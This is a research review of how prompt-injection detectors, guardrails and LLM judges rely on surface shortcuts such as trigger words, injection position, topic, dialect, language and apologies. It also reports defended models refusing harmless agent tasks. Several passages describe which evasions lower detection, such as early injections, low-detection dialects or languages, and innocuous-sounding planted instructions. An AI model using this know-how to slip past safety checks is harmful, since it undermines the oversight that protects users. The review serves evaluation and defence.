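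In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues used NotInject again and reported that inserting a single trigger word raises refusals of harmless text by up to 50 percent. This overstates what they measured. The figure comes from LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1 percent of ordinary requests and 58.5 percent of the NotInject sentences with three trigger words, so the comparison involves three words rather than one, and two different sets of texts. Li and Liu had earlier found that LakeraGuard flagged only 20.4 percent of the same NotInject sentences. LakeraGuard is a commercial service and may have changed between the two studies.

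A better estimate comes from another of Li and colleagues' tests, in which they deleted the trigger words from the sentences and ran the detectors again:

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's, but almost none of Deepset's. This test is still imperfect, because deleting a word can leave a broken sentence. Li and colleagues also describe a control that inserts a neutral technical term instead of a trigger word. They say it had no such effect, but they give no rates for it in their tables.

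### What happens to attacks without the words

A false alarm shows that a word raises the classifier's score, but not that an attack without the word would get through. Suppose a trigger word adds 3 to the log-odds described in the previous section. A harmless sentence whose other features add up to −2 goes from a probability of 0.12 to 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. An attack whose other features add up to −1 scores 0.88 with the word and 0.27 without it, so leaving the word out is enough to evade the classifier. But an attack whose other features add up to +4 still scores 0.98 without the word and is blocked.

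Testers can't learn from harmless text which kind of attack is more common. To find out, they would have to remove the trigger words from working attacks, confirm that the attacks still work, and measure detection again. Li and colleagues didn't do this, and the direct evidence comes from less controlled comparisons.

ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard caught about nine in ten of the PINT attacks and about one in ten of the BIPIA attacks. Vocabulary may not explain the whole gap, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) sorted attacks from several benchmarks by type. Its detector caught about 92 percent of injections that openly override earlier instructions and about 37 percent of subtler ones that look like ordinary task requests and contain no override words. The detector matches known patterns, so this result was expected, and a trained classifier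 might do better.

*The Autonomy Tax* tested defence-trained models on 289 attacks and 61 harmless passages from technical documentation that contained words such as "override". Two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, appear to have made Llama-3 miss more attacks and refuse more harmless passages. Without them, it refused 82.7 percent of the attacks and none of the harmless passages. With StruQ, it refused 37.4 percent of the attacks and 70.5 percent of the harmless passages. With SecAlign, it refused 26.7 percent of the attacks and 24.6 percent of the harmless passages.

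However, those rates mostly reflect how the researchers chose the texts. They picked 160 of the attacks because undefended models had refused them but defended models had complied, and the other 129 because those had got past several defences. The harmless passages were meant to represent a third type of failure, in which a defended model refuses something the undefended model accepts. The test shows that all three types of failure occur, but not how often.

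Results by type of attack only partly support the idea that attacks get through because they lack trigger words. If that were the reason, attacks that try to override instructions should be easier to catch than attacks that use an innocent pretext or disguised wording. StruQ fit this pattern, letting through 68 percent of override attacks, 78 percent of pretext attacks and 86 percent of disguised attacks. SecAlign fit it only in part, letting through 75 percent of override attacks, 73 percent of pretext attacks and 81 percent of disguised attacks.

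The clearest contrast in *The Autonomy Tax* comes from Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. It complied with 53.4 percent of direct harmful requests, which lack the usual jailbreak vocabulary, and with only 2.8 percent of attempts to talk the model out of its constraints, which use that vocabulary. This gap is consistent with the model relying on words to recognize attacks. But the two kinds of attack also ask for different things, and there are no matching figures for the undefended model.

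A trigger word can also be present without having its usual effect, because disturbing how a text is split into tokens can lower detection.

### A late position in the prompt

The training recipe in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) helps explain how position can become a cue. It takes an ordinary task, inserts a second ordinary task into the data as the injection, and trains the model to prefer the answer to the first. The second task is harmless and counts as an injection only because of where it appears. In the original SecAlign, the injected task always came at the end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore whatever came last.

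Li and colleagues tested this by joining two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and asking for both answers. They used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and a small set of competition mathematics problems. They counted any output from which they could not extract an answer as a refusal, including empty and garbled responses. The table gives the refusal rates for MMLU and GPQA.

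| Model and defence | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

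The most striking number, 90 percent for Llama-3 with StruQ, isn't the best evidence of position bias. The Llama-3 prompts put the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate data field. StruQ trains models not to obey instructions in the data field, so ignoring the second question is close to the defence's intended behaviour, even though the system instructions asked for both answers.

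The results for Mistral are more convincing because its prompts put both questions in the same message. With SecAlign, Mistral refused 1.1 percent of first questions on MMLU and 89.6 percent of second questions. Li and colleagues also gave Mistral 173 sets of five questions. With StruQ, the model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onward, while the undefended model kept answering.

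The models may instead have learned to give one answer and then stop, which would produce the same numbers without any suspicion of the second question. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3 wrote much shorter outputs with StruQ than without it, which fits this explanation and theirs equally well. Fine-tuning the same models on single tasks without any injections would have been a useful control. The user's second question goes unanswered in either case, but only a learned suspicion of late text would tell us much about how the defence handles attacks.

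There is direct evidence that an injection's position affects how often an attack succeeds. *SecAlign* (2024) tested StruQ and SecAlign on a benchmark of about 9,100 injections, placed at the start, middle or end of the data. Without a defence, injections at the end succeeded most often, so it made sense to train both defences on injections there. After this training, both protected better against injections at the end than at the start. An attacker who controls a whole document can therefore put the injection at the start, where these defences are weaker. *Meta-SecAlign* varies the position of the injection during training to address this.

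Neither experiment tested a guardrail classifier. The closest evidence is Kale and Vishwanath's finding that position and length alone could nearly match the scores of injection probes on a standard test.

### Subject matter

Li and colleagues' results don't establish their third claim, that defended models handle subjects outside their training data badly, with accuracy drops of up to 40 percent. The largest average drop they list is 18.8 percentage points, from 31.6 to 12.8 percent, for Llama-3 with StruQ. They define topic bias as lower accuracy on unfamiliar subjects than on familiar ones, but they never compared the two. Because they instead compared defended with undefended models on the same exam questions, any general damage from fine-tuning would look like topic bias.

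The position effect also seems to have affected these figures. Li and colleagues say the topic test used one question at a time, but for three of the four defended models, the reported average matches the position test's average over first and second questions. On first questions alone, the defended models' average accuracy was only about 3 to 7 points below the undefended models'.

*The Autonomy Tax* has better evidence that a passage's topic matters. Its 61 harmless passages all contained trigger words, and 30 were about general technical topics while 31 were about security. StruQ on Llama-3 refused 21 of the general passages and 22 of the security passages, so the topic made no difference. SecAlign on Llama-3 refused 1 general passage and 14 security passages, and SecAlign on Mistral refused 2 and 20. The way the researchers selected the passages makes the exact rates unreliable, but a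 gap this wide suggests that SecAlign responds to trigger words mainly when the topic is security. This would fit its training data, in which security tasks are overrepresented among the attacks.

If a defence relies on subject matter, an injection about something innocuous should be hard to detect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this on three detectors, using instructions that sounded harmless but would divert a model from its task. When such an instruction was inside a document, ProtectAIv2 scored it 0.070, and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt Guard 2 scored it 0.005 and 0.003. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the three detectors would flag it.

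*Confidently Wrong* concludes that Prompt Guard 2 responds to harmful content and hardly at all to the presence of a planted instruction. The larger version scored instructions on their own at 0.001 when the wording was harmless and 0.105 when it was harmful. Placing the harmful instruction in a document lowered the score slightly, to 0.072. Because the experiment varies content and setting separately, it provides the most direct evidence of missed attacks among these studies. But even the harmful instructions scored far below 0.5, so harmful content alone would not have triggered the detector.

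However, a defence trained on a narrow set of examples can still stop some unfamiliar attacks. *SecAlign* reports that no attacks succeeded against its defence on InjecAgent, whose injections arrive in tool results and look very different from the training data. Attacks with part of the injected command written in Chinese or Spanish also failed.

### What false alarms do to agents

A chatbot user can rephrase a question after an unjustified refusal, but in an agent, a refusal can stop the whole task. *The Autonomy Tax* measured this on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, allowing up to ten steps for each. The paper's agent software treats a refusal or an unusable command as an error and tries again, so a model that keeps refusing uses up its steps.

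| Model and defence | First steps that failed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

The researchers added attack-like phrases to about 30 percent of the tool results, but these can't explain the failures at the first step, when the model had seen only its instructions and the task. *The Autonomy Tax* attributes the failures to shortcuts. This is plausible for SecAlign, whose first-step failures were all explicit refusals. With StruQ, most were malformed commands, which look more like damage to the model's ability to use tools. Retrying evidently helped Llama-3 with StruQ, which finished four in five tasks despite its first-step failures.

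This damage is avoidable. Meta SecAlign, which uses the newer Llama-3.1, failed on 5.2 percent of first steps and completed 85.6 percent of the tasks.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made guardrails for images and text reject harmless requests with a success rate of up to 84 percent. Such an attack can make a service useless to ordinary users, although it gets no harmful content through by itself. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may then turn off the safety mechanism.

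## Languages, dialects and group identity

Some features that mislead classifiers come from the way a group of people writes. A classifier that reacts to a dialect can block harmless messages written in it or miss harmful ones. Both errors are unfair to the people who use the dialect, but only missing harmful messages directly helps an attacker.

### Early findings on identity terms and dialect

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early research on this problem, which concerned classifiers for online comments. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can mistake words for groups of people for signs of toxicity when those words appear too often in abusive training examples.

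In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a correlation between features of African American English and the toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and every classifier predicted abuse more often for tweets in African American English than for those in standard English.

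Some of the labels were doubtful. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would still be biased, and collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't help. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on these annotators' labels would learn to flag harmless African American English and to miss anti-Black language.

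Classifiers can learn that an alarming word is sometimes harmless if the training data contains enough examples. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which four hate speech classifiers got almost every harmless use of profanity right, but were right only about 18 to 40 percent of the time on slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed.

### Both errors in the same dialect

The two 2019 studies compared different tweets in each dialect, so some of the difference could come from what the tweets said. A paired test avoids this problem. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran one on filters that check a user's text before an image generator makes a picture. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English (2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless). GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in five dialects, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

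Kim and colleagues tested three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier. LatentGuard compares a numerical representation of the prompt with those of known harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation API is a proprietary service that scores text for several categories of harm. The table gives their detection rates on the harmful prompts and, for the first two, their false alarm rates on the harmless ones.

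| Dialect | NSFW-T, harmful caught | NSFW-T, harmless flagged | LatentGuard, harmful caught | LatentGuard, harmless flagged | OpenAI, harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 41.9% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
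| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 41.7% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

Safety classifiers have made both kinds of error on African American English, flagging harmless prompts and missing harmful ones. NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in this dialect as in standard English. OpenAI's API flagged no more than 0.25 percent of the harmless prompts in any dialect, but its detection rate for harmful prompts was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English than in standard English.

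The largest effect in the audit was a 28-point rise in NSFW-T's false alarm rate for Chicano English, but this would not help an attacker because the detection rate rose too. An attacker would look for the dialect with the lowest detection rate. Switching to that dialect from standard English would lower the detection rate by only 2.2 points for NSFW-T (Indian English), 2.7 points for LatentGuard (also Indian English) and 4.6 points for OpenAI's API (Jamaican English).

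OpenAI's API also missed about 1,551 of the 2,216 harmful prompts (about 70 percent) in standard English. This matters far more than the effect of dialect, since Jamaican English added only about 100 misses.

Some of those misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the prompts from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful), and the ones labeled harmful averaged 2.64, between "slightly sensitive" and "moderately harmful". A service that allows mild violence would be right to let some of them through.

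### Checking the translations

A lower detection rate is evidence of bias only if the dialect prompts are as harmful as the originals. To check this, Kim and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate the dialect prompts back into standard English and compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's API gave both versions the same verdict in 98.9 percent of pairs. Claude gave them the same harm rating in 94.9 percent, and a model trained to compare the content of two texts classified the content as unchanged in 98.5 percent.

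This check supports the large effects. For the harmless Chicano English prompts, the content comparison was negative or inconsistent in 6.8 percent of pairs. Even if all of those pairs had produced new false alarms, they would account for less than a quarter of the 28-point rise.

The small effects are less certain. On the harmful prompts, the API gave the original and the back-translation different verdicts in 2.2 percent of pairs, while its detection rate fell by 0.2 to 4.6 points depending on the dialect. Translations that softened the content could explain some of that drop. But an image generator with no guardrail produced about equally harmful pictures from the dialect prompts and the originals, according to two image classifiers, so most of the harmful meaning must have survived translation.

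No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the prompts represent how any community writes.

### What the typo comparison rules out

Filters might react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts until each misspelled version was about as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured these distances in the representation of CLIP, a model that many image generators use to process prompts.

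Typos hardly changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate. Typos matched to Chicano English lowered it by 0.1 points, while the dialect itself raised it by 28.2 points. This rules out the explanation that NSFW-T flags any prompt far enough from standard English in CLIP's representation.

The comparison is less clear for OpenAI's API. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered its detection rate by 2.8 points, more than half of the 4.6-point drop for the dialect itself. For African American English, typos accounted for 1.2 of the 3.1 points. Only the remaining 1.8 and 2.0 points are specific to the dialects, and they are small enough that imperfect translation could account for some of them.

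Comparing dialect with typos also doesn't show which feature of the dialect a filter reacts to. One harmless prompt was for a picture of a boy jumping on a skateboard. NSFW-T scored it 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English. But the dialect version also used the word "sick" to describe the jump, so the filter may have reacted to a slang word with an unpleasant second meaning rather than to the grammar.

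Kim and colleagues argue that filters don't penalise unfamiliar grammar as such, because Indian English had almost no effect. This argument is weak for the harmful prompts, because translation barely changed them. The Indian English versions had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The harmless prompts changed more, with a similarity of 0.75, yet NSFW-T's false alarm rate stayed the same.

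Detection drops for dialects of German and Arabic as well as English. OpenAI's API caught 31.9 percent of the harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1 percent in Bavarian. It caught 27.7 percent in standard Arabic and 25.2 percent in Egyptian Arabic. The difference between standard German and Bavarian is larger than any difference between the standard forms of English, German and Arabic, so a test that covered only standard languages would have missed it.

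Dialect can also change how the main model behaves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences about sensitive subjects. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and almost never when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but the sentences came from Wikipedia, so the experiment shows that dialect can reduce unnecessary refusals. It doesn't show whether harmful requests would also succeed.

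### Measured gaps between languages

Detection can vary much more between languages than it did between the English dialects. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guardrails and seven general language models in English and ten African languages. The test started from questions by African experts such as doctors, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, language models wrote rules for answering it, one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and an automatic quality check removed the worst translations.

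Abdullahi and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

If half of the conversations break the rules, as the design suggests, a guardrail that flagged everything would have a precision of 50 percent and a detection rate of 100 percent, giving an F1 of about 67. The table gives results for eight of the models. DeepSeek-3.1 is a general model used as an LLM judge.

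| Model | English | Conversation translated, rules in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

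Most of the models did much worse in the African languages. PolyGuard is the exception, but its consistency is of little use because all of its scores are below the 67 that a model would get by flagging everything. The first four guardrails apply fixed definitions of harm and can't take new rules, which helps explain why three of them did badly even in English.

The middle column applies to services that write their rules in English. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost about 14 points when only the conversation was in an African language, and a further 30 when the rules were too. Much of the total drop evidently came from having the rules in an African language.

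Error rates also differed among the African languages. With both parts translated, the average was 24 percent in Swahili, 32 percent in Zulu, 42 percent in Luganda and 44 percent in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is uncertain because only 39 test items passed the quality check.

Gaps were smaller for Southeast Asian languages. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 guardrails in English and seven languages of the region. For their general test, they machine-translated material from three English benchmarks and had fluent speakers correct it. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and detection over all thresholds and is 100 for a perfect classifier. For prompts, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the other languages than in English. OpenAI's moderation API dropped from 88.0 to 78.3 and Llama Guard 4 from 92.6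 to 84.6, while the older Llama Guard 3 dropped only from 93.9 to 90.4. Scores were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

Attackers can exploit such gaps. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reviews several studies in which harmful requests succeeded more often after translation into languages with little training data.

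English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap varied by type of harm. Both studied the main model's answers rather than a separate guardrail. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the guardrail Llama Guard 3 scored 66.9 in English and 80.0 in Arabic.

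### One guardrail, two results in Arabic

A guardrail can score equally well in two languages on one test and very differently on another. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared guardrails on a multilingual set of chatbot answers. WildGuard's F1 was 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, while the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard differed by less than 1.5 points between the two languages in either of its settings.

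Sabadin and colleagues got a very different result for the same version of Qwen3Guard, using sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, profanity or open insults. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. The last column gives the AUC for ranking the hateful sentences above the harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance.

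| Guardrail and language | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

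Both guardrails were close to chance in Arabic and Hindi, even though PolyGuard's developers had trained it in both languages. Individual native speakers could classify the sentences well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 86 percent in Arabic and 92 percent in Hindi. Using a larger model didn't help much. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 49.7 percent of the hateful Arabic sentences, and the larger version missed more.

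These guardrails flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi because they flagged fewer Hindi sentences of any kind, which would help an attacker. A tester who measured only false alarms would have concluded that the guardrails treated Hindi best.

Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of the eleven languages, especially because each had only about 20 templates for the hateful sentences. Sabadin and colleagues estimated that Qwen3Guard's highest and lowest miss rates would differ by about 24 points even if it worked equally well in every language. The actual difference was 69 points.

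The test is also limited to one kind of harm, and developers built the guardrails to judge requests to a chatbot. The contrast with *OpenGuardrails* may come from the subtlety of the hateful sentences as well as from who wrote them. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston run or advise a company that develops moderation systems of the kind they favour, although they published their data and tested none of the company's products.

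### Why guardrails do worse in some languages

The most obvious cause is a shortage of labeled examples. None of the models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested had trained on rules and conversations in African languages. When labeled data in a language exists, guardrails can score nearly as well in that language as in English. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained a separate guardrail for each of ten Indic languages, and their F1 scores for user prompts ranged from 0.836 to 0.851, compared with 0.864 for English. Tamil, one of the two hardest languages in Tasawong and colleagues' tests, was less than 3 points behind English. *CREST* (2025) tries to avoid the need for data in every language by training on 13 languages to cover 100 (see the section on repairs).

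Without such data, a guardrail has to apply what it learned in English to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in the languages it studied produced activations in language models that had little in common with those that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in English. The evidence is correlational, but it gives developers a reason to test any probe trained on English activations separately in each language.

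Developers often fill the gap with machine translation, but *SEA-Guard* (2026) notes that it works poorly for many Southeast Asian languages and that translated data often leaves out sensitive local subjects. If developers train and test a guardrail on translated English data, the test can't show how the guardrail handles the way people actually write. Translating each message into English before screening it isn't a complete solution either, because the translation can add toxic content or hide it, as Dan and colleagues point out.

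A single threshold for all languages adds to the differences. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a multilingual toxicity classifier that could barely distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones in any language. Its typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54 percent of the hateful sentences and flagged 42 percent of the harmless ones in French, compared with 25 percent and 58 percent in Portuguese.

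Culture also affects how well guardrails work, but it is harder to measure. Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers write prompts about local festivals, landmarks and public figures. Guardrails handled these well when the intent was clear, but did much worse on requests for content that encouraged people to break local norms or taboos. Average scores for prompts were about 36 points lower than on the general test, in English as well as in the local languages, so language can't be the main reason.

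That drop probably overstates the difficulty of the test on norms. A classifier that scores texts at random gets an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of harmful texts in the test. The general test had about as many harmful prompts as safe ones, while the test on norms had many prompts that annotators labeled "sensitive", which Tasawong and colleagues counted as safe. With a smaller share of harmful prompts, scores would fall even if the guardrails ranked the prompts equally well. For the chatbot answers, where "sensitive" counted as harmful, the drop was only 21 points.

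One experiment suggests that the guardrails lacked local knowledge. Tasawong and colleagues told three LLM judges to consider the norms of the country concerned. On prompts in the local languages, this instruction raised the score of a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text by 7.3 points, but lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and Llama 3.3's by 2.7.

People from the same country also disagree about some of these texts. Thai annotators, for example, disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe. Tasawong and colleagues introduced the "sensitive" label for such cases, but the guardrails usually rated these texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful instead of giving them intermediate scores.

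## Language models as judges: form mistaken for safety

An LLM judge doesn't need labeled attacks, so it avoids some of the shortcuts that fine-tuned guardrails learn from their training sets. But it has learned other shortcuts from ordinary text, where safe answers tend to have a recognisable form. For example, an apology at the start of an answer can change a judge's verdict even when the rest of the answer stays the same.

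### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge reads a single prompt containing a policy that defines "unsafe", the text to assess, and an instruction about how to answer. It then writes its answer token by token, and the service's software reads the verdict from that answer. A judge used as a filter assesses one text at a time and answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers who rank chatbots often have the judge compare two answers to the same request and either name the safer one or declare a tie.

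Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, divide the judgment into two steps:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here x is the text and s is the policy. The function h estimates what kind of harm the text involves and how severe it is, and g applies the policy to that estimate. A test of the second step changed the policy but kept the texts the same. The 13 judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, assessed 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but only about 5 percent changed. Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy.

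The judges were able to follow the new policies better than this suggests. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2 and removed every mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They evidently learned a standard of safety in training that a written policy only partly overrides.

A judge that returns only a label has one detection rate and one false alarm rate, with no threshold that a developer could lower slightly to catch a few more attacks. Fomin concludes that judges can't be smoothly thresholded, but this depends on what the developer can see. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used open models and computed a score from the probabilities of the two possible answers, much as *TWGuard* did for Llama Guard. A developer who receives only the judge's written answer can't do this. Running the judge several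 times with some randomness and counting the verdicts would give a rough score, but at several times the cost. (The section on repairs covers SelfGrader, a score-based alternative.)

### Adding one feature at a time

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured how much the form of an answer affects a judge's choice between two answers. It tested 11 judges from five model families. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five chatbots answered them, which produced 2,303 pairs of answers, half of them about child sexual abuse.

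Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then changed one feature at a time. They added an apology at the start, a made-up source, or a closing offer to help with something else. They also had a language model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, and swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's first test, the judge compared an answer with a modified copy of itself, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the modified copy won minus the percentage that the original won. A judge with no preference scores 0, and one that always picks the modified copy scores 100. In the second test, they added the feature to all of one chatbot's answers, had the judge compare them with a different chatbot's answers, and measured how many percentage points the first chatbot's win rate changed. They ran every comparison in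 both orders and averaged the two, so that position didn't affect the results for the other features.

The first five columns of numbers come from the copy test and the last two from the win-rate test. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured the answer shown first.

| Judge | Apology | Made-up source | Longer wording | Offer of help | Position | Apology, win rate | Position, win rate |
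|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −10 | −25 | −14 | 5 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −4 | −14 | 0 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −7 | −9 | 2 | 1 | 12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −4 | −5 | −17 | −1 | 4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −16 | −12 | 10 | −11 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 66 | −19 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 48 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −12 |
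| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | −9 | −22 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | 8 | −4 | −36 | −8 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven judges strongly favoured the copy with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 means it picked that copy in at least 97 percent of comparisons, although everything after the apology was the same in both copies.

The copy test shows how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference can decide every comparison. The win-rate test is a better guide to strength because the apology has to outweigh real differences between the answers. In that test, the apology moved GPT-4 Turbo's results by 15 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots.

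Position had the largest effect in the win-rate test, up to 29 points, but it is the least useful feature to an attacker. A filter that assesses one answer at a time has no answer order to exploit, and researchers who compare answers can run each comparison in both orders.

The other features had less effect. A made-up source mostly counted against an answer, by up to 8 points in the win-rate test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had expected it to help and do not settle why it didn't. The judges may have been partly right to penalise it, since a false claim is more misleading when it appears to have a source. Longer wording and the offer of help changed win rates by 2 points at most. Earlier studies had found that judges favour longer answers, but in those studies the longer answers could also contain more information.

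### Why an apology looks safe

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, and they often offer to help with something else. Safe answers about misinformation often cite sources. A model trained on such text could learn to treat these features as signs of safety, as guardrails apparently do with refusal language. This explanation fits most of the results for apologies, but if it were right, sources and offers of help should also make an answer look safer, and they mostly didn't. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't examine the judges' training data.

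Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but that comparison can't reveal this problem. If 80 percent of the safe answers in the test contained an apology, a judge that only looked for apologies would agree with people most of the time. The added phrases barely affected Command R Plus, yet it agreed with the annotators on only 62 percent of pairs, tied for the lowest rate. The larger Llama 3 strongly preferred apologies and had the highest rate, 71 percent.

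These agreement rates may penalize a judge for correctly declaring ties, because when two answers were equally safe, annotators were encouraged to pick the better one but the judges were instructed to declare a tie.

### Larger judges and panels

Larger models didn't reliably solve the problem. In the win-rate test, an apology affected the smaller model more in four of the five families, but it affected GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini about equally. The copy test showed no clear pattern by size. Some of the most popular judges were also less repeatable. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran the same comparisons at a setting meant to remove randomness.

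Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three panels that decided by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. The third contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and the larger Llama 3. They chose these three partly because Claude favours the second position and Llama the first. This panel was the least affected by the added features, and it agreed with people about as often as the best single judge did. Apologies and position still influenced its verdicts.

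A majority vote can cancel opposing biases, but most of these judges share a bias toward apologies. If three judges had the same error rate and erred independently, voting would lower an error rate of 40 percent to 35 percent but raise one of 60 percent to 65 percent.

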